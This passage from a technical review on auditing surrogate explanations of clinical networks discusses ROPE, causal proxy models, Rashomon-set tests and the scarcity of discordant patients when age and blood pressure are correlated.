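Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE gains robustness without losing fidelity, which is true of the versions that divide patients into groups and fit a model to each. But a single ROPE rule set matched the network's predictions less often than MUSE did in the first county, so a hospital that wants one short set of rules has to give up some fidelity.

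Agreement in a second county is also indirect evidence about inputs, because age and blood pressure may be just as correlated there. Lakkaraju and colleagues obtained more direct evidence from artificial data. They fitted explanations to networks trained at one correlation between inputs, then changed the correlation. The fidelity of ROPE's explanations fell by less than 10 percent, and MUSE's fell the most. The networks had learned from random labels, so the result may not carry over to clinical networks.

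ROPE has to run the network on altered input values, so it can't be used for a surrogate that explains a network that reads retinal images in terms of age and blood pressure. Where ROPE can be used, it is a sensible default for global surrogates, and the auditor can check its results by querying the network directly.

### Causal proxy models

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained surrogates on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Their networks predicted ratings of one to five stars from restaurant reviews. The pairs came from CEBaB, a collection of 15,089 texts made up of 2,299 original reviews and versions that people had rewritten to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance.

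Write $x$ for a review, $\tilde x$ for the version in which the service has become bad, and $t$ for a marker meaning "make the service bad". The proxy $g$ learns to satisfy

$$g(x)\approx f(x),\qquad g(x,t)\approx f(\tilde x)$$

The first condition is ordinary fidelity. The second trains the proxy on how the network responds to the change, so that it can then predict the response for a review that nobody has rewritten. Another version of the proxy stores each concept in a designated part of its activations, which the analyst can replace to simulate the change.

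Wu and colleagues compared the predicted changes in the network's scores with the actual changes on rewritten reviews. For BERT, the average error was 0.45 when the proxy had trained on rewritten reviews and 0.63 when it had trained on pairs of separate reviews that matched on every concept except one. The best earlier method had an error of 0.74.

One of the methods they compared is very similar to a clinical surrogate. It estimates the four concepts from the review and fits a logistic regression from the concepts to the network's output. Its error was 0.74, and adding the rewritten reviews to its training data lowered it only to 0.73. The proxy's improvement therefore came from teaching it about the differences within each pair. This is a good reason to doubt that adding discordant patients to the training data would fix a surrogate of named ECG measures.

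Hospitals can imitate the pairs of separate reviews by pairing patients who differ in age but match on every other recorded measure. Such patients will also differ in ways nobody recorded, and the proxy's estimate of the effect of age will include the effects of those differences. Hospitals have no equivalent of the rewritten reviews, because nobody can edit a tracing to show the same heart 20 years younger. Without an equivalent, they also couldn't repeat the evaluation, which used the rewritten reviews as the correct answer.

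Several later methods address parts of this problem:

- *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) considers it a major disadvantage that every network needs its own proxy. It uses a language model to write the altered texts, or matches similar examples, and so can explain any network.
- *MCCE* (2024) stands for "missingness-aware causal concept explainer" and is meant for cases where some concepts are unrecorded, which is the usual situation with ECGs. Its experiments include causal proxy models as a baseline.
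- *DiConStruct* (2024) fits a surrogate that contains a causal model of the concepts. To explain a prediction, it adds or removes a concept in that model and recalculates the surrogate's output.

The last approach's answers come from the surrogate's causal model, so an auditor would still have to compare them with the network's response to a real change.

### Tests that use a Rashomon set

Two studies from 2026 examine explanations by comparing many models of about equal accuracy. In one, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on each of two data sets, California house prices and wine quality. They kept the models whose errors were within 15 percent of the lowest and explained them with SHAP and LIME. They then added a fixed amount to one feature at a time and checked five expected relations. For example, changing the top-ranked feature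 should move the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one.

For house prices, that relation failed in 6 percent of cases with both SHAP and LIME. For wine, which has 11 correlated chemical features, it failed in 26 percent of cases with SHAP and 20 percent with LIME. On average, 26 to 33 percent of the features that an explanation ranked as irrelevant still affected the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. When SHAP gave two models different top features, each model was usually no more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was.

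Auditors shouldn't count every failure as an error in the explanation. Suppose a linear model gives blood pressure a weight of 3 and age a weight of 1, and a patient is 0.1 standard deviations above average on pressure and 2 above on age. Interventional SHAP correctly gives 0.3 to pressure and 2 to age, because it measures how far each entry moves this patient's output from the average. Adding one standard deviation to pressure changes the output by 3, and adding one to age changes it by 1, so the relation fails even though the scores are right. Spieker and colleagues say that a failure calls for further analysis and does not necessarily mean that the explainer is wrong.

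Spieker and colleagues also found that LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly all the models. This could mean that the models rely most on the same feature, or that LIME gives similar explanations of different models. They don't determine which. None of the neural networks they trained was accurate enough to include in either set.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in random aspects of training, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. They then compared which features four explanation methods highlighted when two networks gave the same answer. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least agreement. They note that such differences don't prove that the networks compute their answers differently. Still, a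 hospital that retrains its network should fit and test a new surrogate, even if accuracy has not changed.

Both studies collect rival models of an outcome. Collecting rival surrogates of one network would be more useful for detecting substitution. The auditor could keep every surrogate above a chosen fidelity, query the network by changing age and pressure, and discard the surrogates whose responses differ from the network's. The range of model reliance among the remaining surrogates would then show how far the queries had narrowed down which inputs the network uses. Neither study tries this, but existing tools would suffice.

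### Which tests to run first

For a network that takes a table, the auditor should begin with direct queries, because they measure reliance itself:

1. Change age and the correlated measures separately and in pairs, and compare the network's responses with the surrogate's.
2. Look at real discordant patients, to make sure that the responses aren't peculiar to artificial records.
3. Recombine the entries and compare the surrogate with rivals that leave out each suspect variable.
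4. Calculate the decorrelated importance of each input if a single figure for the population is needed.
5. Plant known dependences if the hospital intends to use the same surrogate method on other networks.

If the surrogate fails the first step, the auditor can report the network's responses directly and drop the surrogate.

With an image or ECG network, the direct queries are not available, and the order changes:

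1. Fit rival surrogates, using the most accurate measurements available. If they tie, report the correlated variables as a group.
2. Fit the surrogate to a quantity with a known source, to see how much weight age receives when it has no influence.
3. Compare the rivals on discordant patients, chosen by accurate measurements.
4. Edit the images or activations, and check that each edit changes only the intended variable.

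If the surrogate uses the network's activations, a comparison with randomly weighted copies of the network should come before the first step. The second and third steps are the most likely to expose substitution without altering the signal, but the third requires enough discordant patients.

### When discordant patients run out

Suppose age and usual pressure follow a joint normal distribution, and call patients discordant if their standardised age and pressure differ by at least 2. With an average age of 55 (standard deviation 10) and an average pressure of 130 (standard deviation 20), a 65-year-old with a pressure of 110 just qualifies. The difference has a variance of $2(1-\rho)$, so the share of discordant patients is

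$$2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{2}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Correlation | Discordant patients in 10,000 | Patients needed to find 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,573 | 636 |
| 0.4 | 679 | 1,473 |
| 0.5 | 455 | 2,198 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 64,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 13 million |

In the cuff example, the network outputs −1 for patients who are one standard deviation above average in age and one below in blood pressure. For these patients, the surrogate that includes age predicts −0.26 on average, and the one without it predicts −0.80. Because the network's outputs contain no noise, 16 such patients would be enough to separate the two surrogates clearly. But at a correlation of 0.9, a hospital with 10,000 patients would probably have no such patients.

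Reweighting makes use of mildly discordant patients too, but it reaches its limit sooner. For jointly normal measures, weights that make age and pressure independent leave an effective sample of

$$n\,\frac{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}{1-\rho^2}$$

patients. With 10,000 patients this is about 7,100 at a correlation of 0.4. At 0.5 it reaches zero, because the variance of the weights becomes infinite and a few extreme patients dominate the result. An auditor who has only ordinary patients with a correlation of 0.8 can't make the two variables independent by reweighting.

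Real data may contain more discordant patients than these figures suggest, but many of them are old people whose blood pressure is low only because they take drugs for it. These patients complicate the test, because a retinal network that gives one of them a high risk could be responding to age or to damage from before the treatment. The auditor would need to exclude treated patients, which leaves even fewer discordant ones, or look for a population in which age and blood pressure are less closely related.
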